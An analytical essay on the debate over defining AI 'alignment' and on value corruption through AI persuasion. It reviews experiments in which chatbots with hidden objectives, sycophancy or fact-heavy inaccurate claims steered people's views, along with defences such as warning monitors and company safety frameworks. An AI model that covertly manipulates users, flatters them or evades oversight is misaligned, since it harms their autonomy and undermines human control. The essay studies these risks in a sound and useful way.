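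An unaligned AI might persuade people to change their values, and aligned AI systems can't do the same to it if no argument will change its goal. They could try to win back the people it has persuaded, but then what people value would depend on which side argues more effectively. People might keep their share of the world's resources and still lose the values they meant to use it for.

In the discussion under his post, Christiano said the post should probably have included a related failure, in which people give their resources to some unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". He also worried that AI would give people who don't understand or care about the long-term future new opportunities to mess it up. A manipulator would try to create such opportunities.

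Dai thought the assumption was better treated as a goal than taken for granted. He saw a basic tension between keeping an AI corrigible and keeping it competitive, because people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. An AI that respects its operator's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the operator's real goals, especially when unaligned AI systems can exploit those mistakes.

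Christiano replied that a corrigible AI should serve the operator's short-term preferences *on reflection*, such as a preference to gain flexible influence and remain in control of it. He noted that users often can't tell whether they are in control, so their present opinion can't be the standard. Another commenter found this confusing, because people on reflection will disagree with their present selves about many things, and an AI that follows their reflective preferences is likely to make the actual user unhappy.

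Bob's AI would be in that position. Once Alice's letters begin to work, Bob may tell it to stop being so suspicious of his family. If it obeys, it stops defending him just when he needs protection. If it refuses, it risks mistaking his objection for a sign of corruption, as the AI in Dai's upload proposal could do with its operators' objections.

### What a defender has to get right

Defence can keep pace with manipulation only if Bob's AI sees the messages before they influence him. This is easy with email but hard when Alice repeats her AI's suggestions over dinner. Defence is also hard when the influence is spread over a year and no single message looks unusual.

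It then has to tell a manipulative argument from a sound one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface for exposing manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives but no explicit instructions about tactics steered users toward harmful financial and emotional decisions. So Alice wouldn't need to know how to manipulate anyone herself.

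Bob's AI can't tell Alice's objective from her letter, though. It can check her facts, but they may all be true and carefully selected. If she argues that wild places have no value apart from the people who enjoy them, checking facts won't settle the question. Bob's AI needs the philosophical ability to judge that argument before the letter arrives, and this is the ability that Dai wanted researchers to work on.

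Bob also has to trust the warnings, and even a fairly accurate defender could lose his trust. Suppose he meets 1,000 honest arguments and 10 manipulative ones in a year, and his AI classifies 95% of each kind correctly. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the manipulative arguments and 50 of the honest ones. About five out of six warnings will be false alarms, and Bob will probably start to ignore them. If he instead trusts the warnings too much, the false alarms will steer him away from good reasons to change his mind.

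### How persuasive AI already is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

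Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective approach. Models told to do this shifted opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. However, the extra claims were often inaccurate. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

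The researchers also trained a system to predict which of at least 12 replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the average shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The method is a modest form of the search that worried Dai, because it selects whatever changes people's minds, whether or not it ought to. It also makes limits on commercial AI less useful to Bob, since Alice could use a small model without them.

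*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared leading models with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three compared participants' opinions on UK policies with those of a control group that had a neutral chat.

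| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance. When the researchers instead limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words and it replied in under a second.

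In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

Some of this supports Shah's hope. If AI's advantage comes from speed and volume, an equally capable AI on Bob's side has the same advantage and could check dozens of claims while he reads the first one. Bob can't do much checking himself. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

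Even if their AIs are evenly matched, Alice and Bob might not control the outcome. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that when both sides use the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that supply them, which can decide what positions their models argue for. If Alice's AI and Bob's AI come from the same company, that company also decides how well Bob's AI can defend him.

### Opinions, donations and values

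None of these experiments shows AI corrupting anyone's values. Someone who cares about children's health may come to support a sugar tax after hearing figures about tooth decay. Their opinion of the tax changed because their beliefs did, but they still care about the same thing. If the figures are right, they would probably endorse the change on reflection. Giving 21p more to a charity doesn't show that a person's priorities have changed either. To detect value corruption, researchers would have to measure what people care about more generally, then check whether they stand by the change after hearing the other side and learning how the persuader worked.

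Most of the effects also faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

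A remaining shift of about two points after a 14-minute conversation is small, but people talk to AI far more often than that. If these shifts added up, ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points. The effect might instead level off after the first few conversations, or each conversation might renew an effect that would otherwise fade. The researchers leave this question for future work. It is the most important one for Bob, because Alice has a year and his values are more likely to change under repeated persuasion than in response to one good argument.

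### Tests of defences

Several experiments in 2026 tested ways to protect people from AI persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a campaign's chatbot. The chatbot used the most effective instructions from the 2025 experiments, including one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings in two experiments with 3,208 people.

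*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied flattery. The researchers recruited 2,800 people, and those who reported a dispute with someone discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and some were also told how this can do harm. After the discussion, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

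In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built the nearest thing to an AI that guards Bob. It is a separate program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and gives warnings through an animated dog. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. Some people learned about such tactics beforehand, and others got a warning when one occurred. Within each group, some also had to respond to a prompt.

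| Defence | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying that the content is AI-generated | Opinion shifted by 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| The same label plus the chatbot's instructions | Opinion shifted by 6.3 points | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| AI-literacy warning | About 48% less persuasion | *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* |
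| Warning that the chatbot is sycophantic | People saw the chatbot differently, but it influenced them as much | *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* |
| Warning at the moment of manipulation | People followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, against 71.7% with no warning | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
| The same warning with a required written response | People followed 63.0%, not a statistically clear improvement | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
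| Briefing beforehand | No statistically clear improvement | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |

The plain AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to a chatbot. This suggests a problem with the European Union's AI Act, which has required chatbot providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do cut the effect by half, but that depends on an honest sender, and Alice won't attach her AI's instructions to her letters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize that such disclosures can mislead and want them to be binding and open to audit.

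Warnings about flattery may have failed when other warnings worked because a flatterer tells people what they already want to believe. A political chatbot tries to change people's views, so a reason to resist helps them keep the views they have. The results from *AI Watchdog* fit this guess. Participants could flag messages that seemed manipulative, but they flagged only 4% of the flattering ones and followed the associated recommendations 77% of the time. If the guess is right, warnings will help Bob least against a manipulator who appeals to his existing inclinations, as Alice's AI did when it pressed on his doubts.

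The dog's timely warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message. So a defender may be able to protect Bob without teaching him to recognize manipulation. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain, because each group had only about 30 people. The choices were also about trips and presentations, where people have little reason to resent a warning.

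These tests probably overstate how well the defences work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their chatbot from learning which notice people had seen, so that it couldn't adapt. That made the experiment cleaner, but a capable manipulator would notice the warning and work around it, perhaps by cheerfully admitting its aim to seem more honest. The tests also didn't give participants an equally capable AI to answer the persuader's arguments as they arrived, which is Shah's main hope.

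One defence would need very little competence, because the AI wouldn't have to tell good arguments from bad ones. Before anyone tries to persuade him, Bob could tell his AI to delay any irreversible decision for most of a year. Going by the September follow-up, about 85% of the effect of a single conversation would have worn off by the time he decided. This would work well against a stranger with one chance to persuade him. But Alice can write every week, so the delay would protect Bob from her only if his AI also withheld some of her letters, and it would then have to judge which ones to withhold.

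## How the division affects research priorities

Whether anyone builds the AI that guards Bob depends partly on which problems researchers regard as theirs. People who argue about this often confuse three questions: whether motivation can be distinguished from competence, what "alignment" should cover, and which work is most urgent. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Dai found the distinction between motivation and competence useful but denied that it separates urgent work from less urgent work. Someone else might find the distinction hopelessly blurred and still agree with Christiano about what to work on next.

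### Who gets the word

Christiano called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger objected to the term in an email discussion that included many people from MIRI. Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, how developers can get an AI to act on their behalf. Christiano thought his definition fit this problem, because developers whose AI is trying to do what they want seem to have solved it. When Dai complained that the definition moved two problems out of alignment, Christiano replied that "moved" wasn't quite right. None of the definitions Bensinger had proposed covered defending people's values against other AIs. There had been many imprecise definitions, only some of them broad enough to include Dai's problems.

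Dai was thinking of MIRI's publications, which had once called its goal "Friendliness", including working out what people really value, and had then adopted "alignment" as an apparently exact synonym. Christiano pointed to what he believed was MIRI's first use of the word, for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and said this was basically his own definition. Dai disagreed, arguing that if H misunderstands their own values and wants something harmful, an AI that tries to provide it could be aligned in Christiano's sense without pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano answered that doing what H wants is a beneficial goal, especially since he meant "wants" in an idealized sense. The early definition is too vague on this point to settle the dispute.

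Christiano's better argument was about how people already used the word "alignment". He thought essentially all of MIRI's work fell within the narrow sense, as did every topic in Arbital's alignment section except mindcrime, which he called borderline. He argued that if a word is split into two senses and nearly all its existing uses fit one of them, the word should keep that sense. He also objected that the wide sense includes many problems people would face even if nobody built AI, which he compared to counting physics problems as part of alignment.

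Dai suggested limiting the word "alignment" to problems that AI makes much worse, because AI researchers are responsible for those, and problems whose best solution may lie in AI design, because researchers can help with them. Both of his own problems qualify, but so do many that few people would call alignment, such as the effect of automation on wages.

Dai mainly worried that listeners would draw the wrong conclusions. If Christiano said that alignment was the most urgent problem, someone who knew MIRI's usage would think he meant the wide problem. Christiano or someone else might also write that they were cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work. A reader who knew that he called this work "value alignment", and that MIRI used "aligned AI" to mean AI that reliably pursues beneficial goals, might then think the wide problem was easier than the writer meant to suggest, or that researchers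 disagreed about its difficulty more than they did.

Dai and Christiano nearly agreed on new terms. Dai first proposed "alignment" for the wide sense and "AI motivation" for the narrow one. Christiano thought "AI motivation" sounded like the study of what motivates machines and would strike people as anthropomorphic. He suggested "beneficial AI" for the wide sense. Dai said this was the best choice on the merits and that he would accept it if everyone could switch. Christiano guessed that MIRI wouldn't, because Bensinger had wanted a term that let people discuss engineering without being drawn into debates about bad actors and moral philosophy. A smaller remedy was for Christiano to describe his goal as "de dicto value alignment". Dai said that if he did so consistently, most of the worry would go away.

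Dai's problems also needed names, because it is hard to recruit people to work on a problem when any name for it starts an argument. Christiano avoided "value corruption" because people tend to hear it as a wish to keep values fixed, and Dai admitted that "value drift" has the same drawback. Christiano thought the most pressing need was a name for the study of how values change and what makes them change in ways people don't endorse.

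### What people mean by it now

The word "alignment" has since spread well beyond the people who were arguing about it in 2018. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align, and with what. They distinguish three ideals that give different answers. The last column of the table below is an inference from their definitions, except for the use of AI for persuasion, which they themselves place under malicious use, within Social Judiciousness.

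| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Where Dai's problems fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behavior they can measure locally | Developers' intentions | Outside, unless someone sets them as a task |
| Social Judiciousness | AI in realistic use | An external standard of what is good for society | Value protection is inside; value clarification may help to set the standard |
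| Takeover Avoidance | What a very advanced AI optimizes for | Targets that don't lead to a takeover | Outside, unless an AI manipulates people to gain power |

Intent alignment doesn't fit any of these well. Under Task Reliability, an AI is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output in some respect. The assistant that buys apples for an orange-lover is therefore misaligned, whereas Christiano considers it aligned. Takeover Avoidance is closer because it concerns what an AI aims at, but an AI could have no interest in taking over or in what H wants.

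Jha and colleagues mainly argue that these ideals compete. If developers train a model to make up fewer facts, it will spread less misinformation, but it will also be more capable, so someone worried about takeover may object unless the developers add specific safeguards. In another example, closer to Dai's concerns, developers might give a chatbot better access to the facts so that it can push back on a user's pet theory instead of flattering them. This could protect the user's thinking, but it also makes it easier for an AI company to override what its users believe, which someone who fears concentrated power may not want.

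Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal could unify all three, since a step toward one can be a step away from another. That reason is not enough, because a broad goal can be useful even when its parts conflict. Doctors still find the word "health" useful, though a drug can help the heart and harm the liver. Arbital's "good outcomes" is a similarly broad goal, and researchers who adopt it have to weigh its parts against each other. The paper also doesn't establish how often the ideals conflict. It accepts that some work, such as filtering training data, may serve more than one ideal with little harm to the others. It leaves later research to measure, for example, how often reducing made-up facts increases a model's ability to scheme.

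Their most useful advice here is that researchers shouldn't treat differences of policy as differences of scientific scope. Christiano had left most errors about values out of alignment because he thought they were less urgent and would need different techniques. Of these two reasons, only the second is, by this advice, a reason to put problems in separate fields.

Other writers have tried to divide the single problem or restate it. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* argues that talk of one Alignment Problem conflates several technical and social problems and obscures how markets and institutions shape AI. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, recasts alignment as a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Like Bostrom, LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem.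 Asking "for whom" changes the description of Alice's scheme to get Bob to sign away the wood. Her AI is aligned with her but not with him, so his loss counts as an alignment failure even though the AI did what she wanted. The question helps less with value clarification, because Bob may not know what he wants even when everyone agrees that an AI should serve him.

Carlsmith sets a lower bar for solving alignment. He mostly cares about avoiding an AI takeover and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and he doesn't think this requires sophisticated philosophy. He observes that in everyday life hardly anyone has much sense of what other people would value on reflection. Dai replied that people manage without knowing this only because they rarely push each other into radically unfamiliar situations. He added that Carlsmith's case against needing philosophy relied on a contested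 answer in metaethics, which, if correct, would itself be a sophisticated philosophical achievement.

The bar also depended on what is valuable. A commenter imagined AI systems with legal rights and strange goals that gradually and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and power while humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith said he would call this a takeover if AI systems not descended from humans ended up with most of the power. Whether it was a *bad* takeover depended partly on how good the resulting future was, and judging that requires value clarification, or working out what makes a future good. Carlsmith saw that reserving "misaligned" for AI systems that seek power uncooperatively would avoid this problem. On that definition, the lawful AI systems would be aligned even if the future they produced was worth very little.

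### Taking urgency out of the definition

Soon after Dai objected, Christiano wrote that he shouldn't have given lower urgency as a reason for preferring the narrow sense of "alignment", and that it was bad to use a definition to "implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research". It wasn't obvious to him that alignment was a higher priority than the problems Dai raised. He wanted to be able to discuss and try to solve them separately, and to compare their value. He also granted that the word "alignment" already had some momentum, which made any choice of definition a bit loaded.

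Christiano later took back part of this after rereading his post and deciding that it basically expressed what he had meant. He thought the wide definition was worse because it mixed important problems with many less important ones, while the narrow definition picked out one important problem and didn't claim to include them all. Dai asked why it wouldn't be better still to have a word for each. Christiano still said that motivation contained the most urgent part, but he agreed to hedge more.

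People can ask for reasons and disagree when someone claims that motivation is the most urgent problem, but they may accept that ranking without noticing if it is part of a definition. Dai said that even when everyone knew he was using Christiano's definition, he felt he was implicitly agreeing with Christiano's priorities. Shah was willing to support the split purely as a way of dividing the work, but he suspected that by then the split would be hard to separate from the claim about urgency.

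Dai wanted to make sure that other people weren't discouraged from working on value corruption before they had looked at the problem and formed their own view. He wasn't trying to recruit Christiano to work on it. Such discouragement could affect even someone who stays in mainstream alignment research, because Dai expected some directions within programs such as factored cognition and debate to be more useful for motivation and others for preventing value corruption. A student who hears that motivation is the urgent part will probably choose the directions that help with motivation.

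### The estimates of 2018

Christiano said his reasons for putting motivation first were entirely quantitative and depended on facts that could have been different. He thought there was a more than one-third chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years. He seems to have counted in subjective years because AI might pack much more change into a calendar year. In those scenarios, he thought misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. One third of 20% is about 6.7%, or roughly 0.3% per subjective year. He guessed that efforts to influence how society's values change were about ten times less cost-effective.

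Dai put both risks, misalignment and value corruption, above 20% in those scenarios. All these figures are opinions from a 2018 comment thread. Dai didn't know how to argue for his, and Christiano described his own as a pretty rough calculation.

Dai took the factor of ten to mean that value corruption would reduce the future's value by only 2%. He couldn't see how that fit with Christiano's belief that most people don't care how their values change. Christiano explained that the factor described how much good the work would do, not how much was at stake. Even an enormous problem can be a poor use of someone's time if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

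Before asking about the 2%, Dai had brought up how many people were already working on each problem. He believed that about 20 researchers worked full-time mostly on AI's motivation, and that none worked on value corruption. He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a risk X times as big as another should have about X times as many people working on it. By that rule, value corruption should have at least two researchers even if it were only a tenth as big a risk.

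One way to justify this rule is to assume that returns diminish logarithmically. Suppose that n researchers working on a problem of size S produce a benefit of S × ln(n), where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each doubling of the field adds the same amount. One more researcher then adds about S/n. If motivation has size 10 and 20 researchers, the next one adds about 10/20 = 0.5. If value corruption has size 1, the next researcher there adds about 1/n, which equals 0.5 when n is 2. The exact figures for adding one whole person are:

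| Researcher added | Calculation | Added benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 21st on motivation | 10 × ln(21/20) | 0.49 |
| 2nd on value corruption | 1 × ln(2/1) | 0.69 |
| 3rd on value corruption | 1 × ln(3/2) | 0.41 |

When one person works on value corruption and 20 work on motivation, the next researcher does more good on value corruption. Once two people work on value corruption, the next researcher should work on motivation. If the two problems were equally large, as Dai believed, value corruption should get as many researchers as motivation. If value corruption were a hundred times smaller, it should get one researcher for every hundred on motivation.

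The formula fails when nobody works on a problem, because ln(0) is minus infinity and the first researcher would be infinitely valuable. Replacing ln(n) with ln(1 + n) fixes this. The first researcher on value corruption then adds ln(2), or 0.69, and the second adds 0.41. The 21st researcher on motivation adds 0.47, which is more than the second adds on value corruption, so value corruption should get one researcher instead of two. Both versions imply that zero is too few. But both assume that the earliest work on a problem is the most productive. If people working alone on value corruption make no progress because no one can check their reasoning, the first researcher might add almost nothing, and the field would need a larger group before it was worth joining.

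Christiano thought the rule was roughly right. He expected the more tractable of two risks to deserve perhaps two to ten times more resources relative to its size, and he said he would be happy with about ten times as many people working on motivation as on value change. He also acknowledged that the next unit of effort might do more good on the less urgent problem. So his factor of ten must have described the overall division of people between the two fields, which is not by itself a reason for the next researcher to choose motivation.

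The practical disagreement was therefore much smaller than the disagreement about risk. Dai wanted at least two people working on how AI changes people's values, when there were none. Christiano's ratio also implies two for every 20 people working on motivation, and a hundred if a thousand people work on motivation. Christiano said he would be happy to fund such work, and that it was a leading contender for what he would do himself if alignment came to seem unappealing. Three years later he published his essay on sheltering reflection from competition.

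### Where two companies put manipulation

AI companies' safety frameworks are more informative than a count of researchers, which can't show whether a definition discouraged anyone from working on a problem. The frameworks list the risks that a company tests its models for before release, and OpenAI and Google have both had to decide where manipulation belongs in theirs.

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), omits persuasion. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead handle persuasion through measures including its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using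 its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people.

OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for a tracked risk, which has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

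Value corruption would be unlikely to meet these criteria, however serious it was. If an entire country came to want things its people would once have rejected, the change would count as severe only if it led to deaths or financial losses. It might be irremediable, since people may not want to change back. But it would also have to be measurable, and even the best persuasion experiments have measured opinions and donations instead of deeper values.

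OpenAI still counts persuasion when it is a means to some other harm. Its research categories cover risks that need more work but don't yet meet its criteria, and one of them is a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, including by deceiving people when necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. OpenAI did move nuclear and radiological risks into that group. It said that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it was supporting standards and laws for showing where content comes from. These may help against forgeries, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling content as AI-generated did not reduce persuasion.

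Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google did the opposite when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had built new evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded people's attitudes and randomly assigned them to a baseline without AI, an AI that steered them explicitly, or an AI that steered them less explicitly. They then measured attitudes and behavior again. They examined both whether manipulation worked and how likely the models were to attempt it.

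The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* places harmful manipulation under misuse, together with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A separate part covers misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes contexts, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still at an early stage. It recommends the same level of security for a model that reaches it as for one that could help with biological weapons. But it argues against measures that would hold back innovation much, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

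Google also considers what other companies' models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it judges the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low. This makes sense for one company, but it does little to reassure Bob, because if small open models can be made nearly as persuasive as large ones, every company can correctly say that its own model adds little to the danger.

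Alice's scheme would count as misuse, although Google is concerned with harm on a far larger scale than one wood. The assistant that gets H hooked on video clips while sincerely trying to improve H's evenings is harder to place. Nobody is misusing it, and it isn't undermining human control. Google's lowest threshold for misalignment concerns a model that is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading oversight, to do that.

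Neither company treats manipulation as an alignment problem, yet one stopped testing for it before release and the other started. So leaving a problem out of alignment doesn't necessarily reduce work on it. It seems to matter more whether the problem is on a list that commits the company to run tests. The list may not be the cause, though, since a company that thinks persuasion isn't very dangerous has a reason both to remove it from the list and to stop testing for it.

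Classification probably has more influence on what the tests measure. Misuse tests measure what a malicious person could get a model to do, which is the right thing to test in Alice's case. DeepMind's interest in how readily models manipulate goes somewhat further. But to find out whether a helpful assistant corrupts its users' values, a company would have to follow people who use it normally for months or years and check whether they have come to want things they would earlier have rejected.

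### Problems that leaders can't see

In November 2025, Dai gave a different reason to work on neglected problems. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to allow an AI's deployment while the problem looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment even though nobody has solved it. Dai argues that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.

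Suppose leaders will release a powerful AI as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders can see. They can see the problem of making models follow instructions, which will take ten years to solve, but not the risk that a helpful AI might corrupt its users' values, which will take twelve. They release the AI in year 10, two years too early. If more researchers work on instruction-following and solve it in seven years, the release comes five years too early. If someone instead makes the leaders understand value corruption, they wait until year 12. This is why Dai thinks that making a problem legible when it is illegible to leaders is almost as good as solving it, and a higher priority than working directly on either type of problem.

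The argument also makes his old worry about the word "alignment" more serious. In 2018, he feared that readers would misjudge the difficulty of the wide problem. The same misunderstanding could lead leaders to release an AI if they hear that researchers have solved alignment in the narrow sense and take this to mean that the AI is safe. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable similarly excludes problems that nobody yet knows how to test for.

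Commenters doubted that leaders would wait even for problems they can see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. If leaders in the example will release the AI in year 7 regardless, finishing the work on instructions by then removes one problem, and telling them about value corruption achieves nothing. So Dai's advice depends heavily on how cautious leaders are. It also implies that after making a problem legible, a researcher should consider moving to another, because from then on, solving the legible problem brings deployment closer.

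Dai also anticipated the objection, which he attributed to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve a less legible one. For example, training today's models on human ratings of their answers might teach researchers things they will need to align much more capable systems. Dai responded by asking whether there are even less legible problems, which would be safer and more valuable to work on.

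Another commenter worried more about side effects than timing, and thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example was the same training on people's ratings. The assistant that learned to earn high scores by getting H hooked on video clips shows how that might happen.

Legibility might also be a fairly good guide to importance. One critic suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and feared that Dai would divert scarce researchers from urgent work to navel-gazing. The critic asked for examples, then repeated the argument for postponement, saying that most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until people had built a corrigible AI. In reply to the request, Dai cited a philosopher who considered such problems important but had found little interest in them among AI researchers. That supports Dai's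 claim that the problems are illegible, but researchers would show the same lack of interest if they were right to ignore them.

Many readers had asked for examples, and within a week Dai published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. His list includes the effect of power on people's values, AI manipulating people intentionally or unintentionally, and, in another copy of the list, the need for AI to be good at philosophy. Judged by company policy, intentional manipulation has become partly legible, since Google now tests for it, but unintentional manipulation has not. Forethought has since interviewed Dai about illegible problems, AI persuasion, and whether AI's wisdom will lag behind its other abilities, so at least one research group is paying attention.

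Dai wrote that it was hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all of these problems clear to the people who need to understand them. He thought future AI advisers might help, although they would have to be good at philosophy. It might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't make major decisions based only on the ones they can. But a leader who accepts this argument can never confirm that the last hidden problem has been found, and would need some other way to decide how long to wait.
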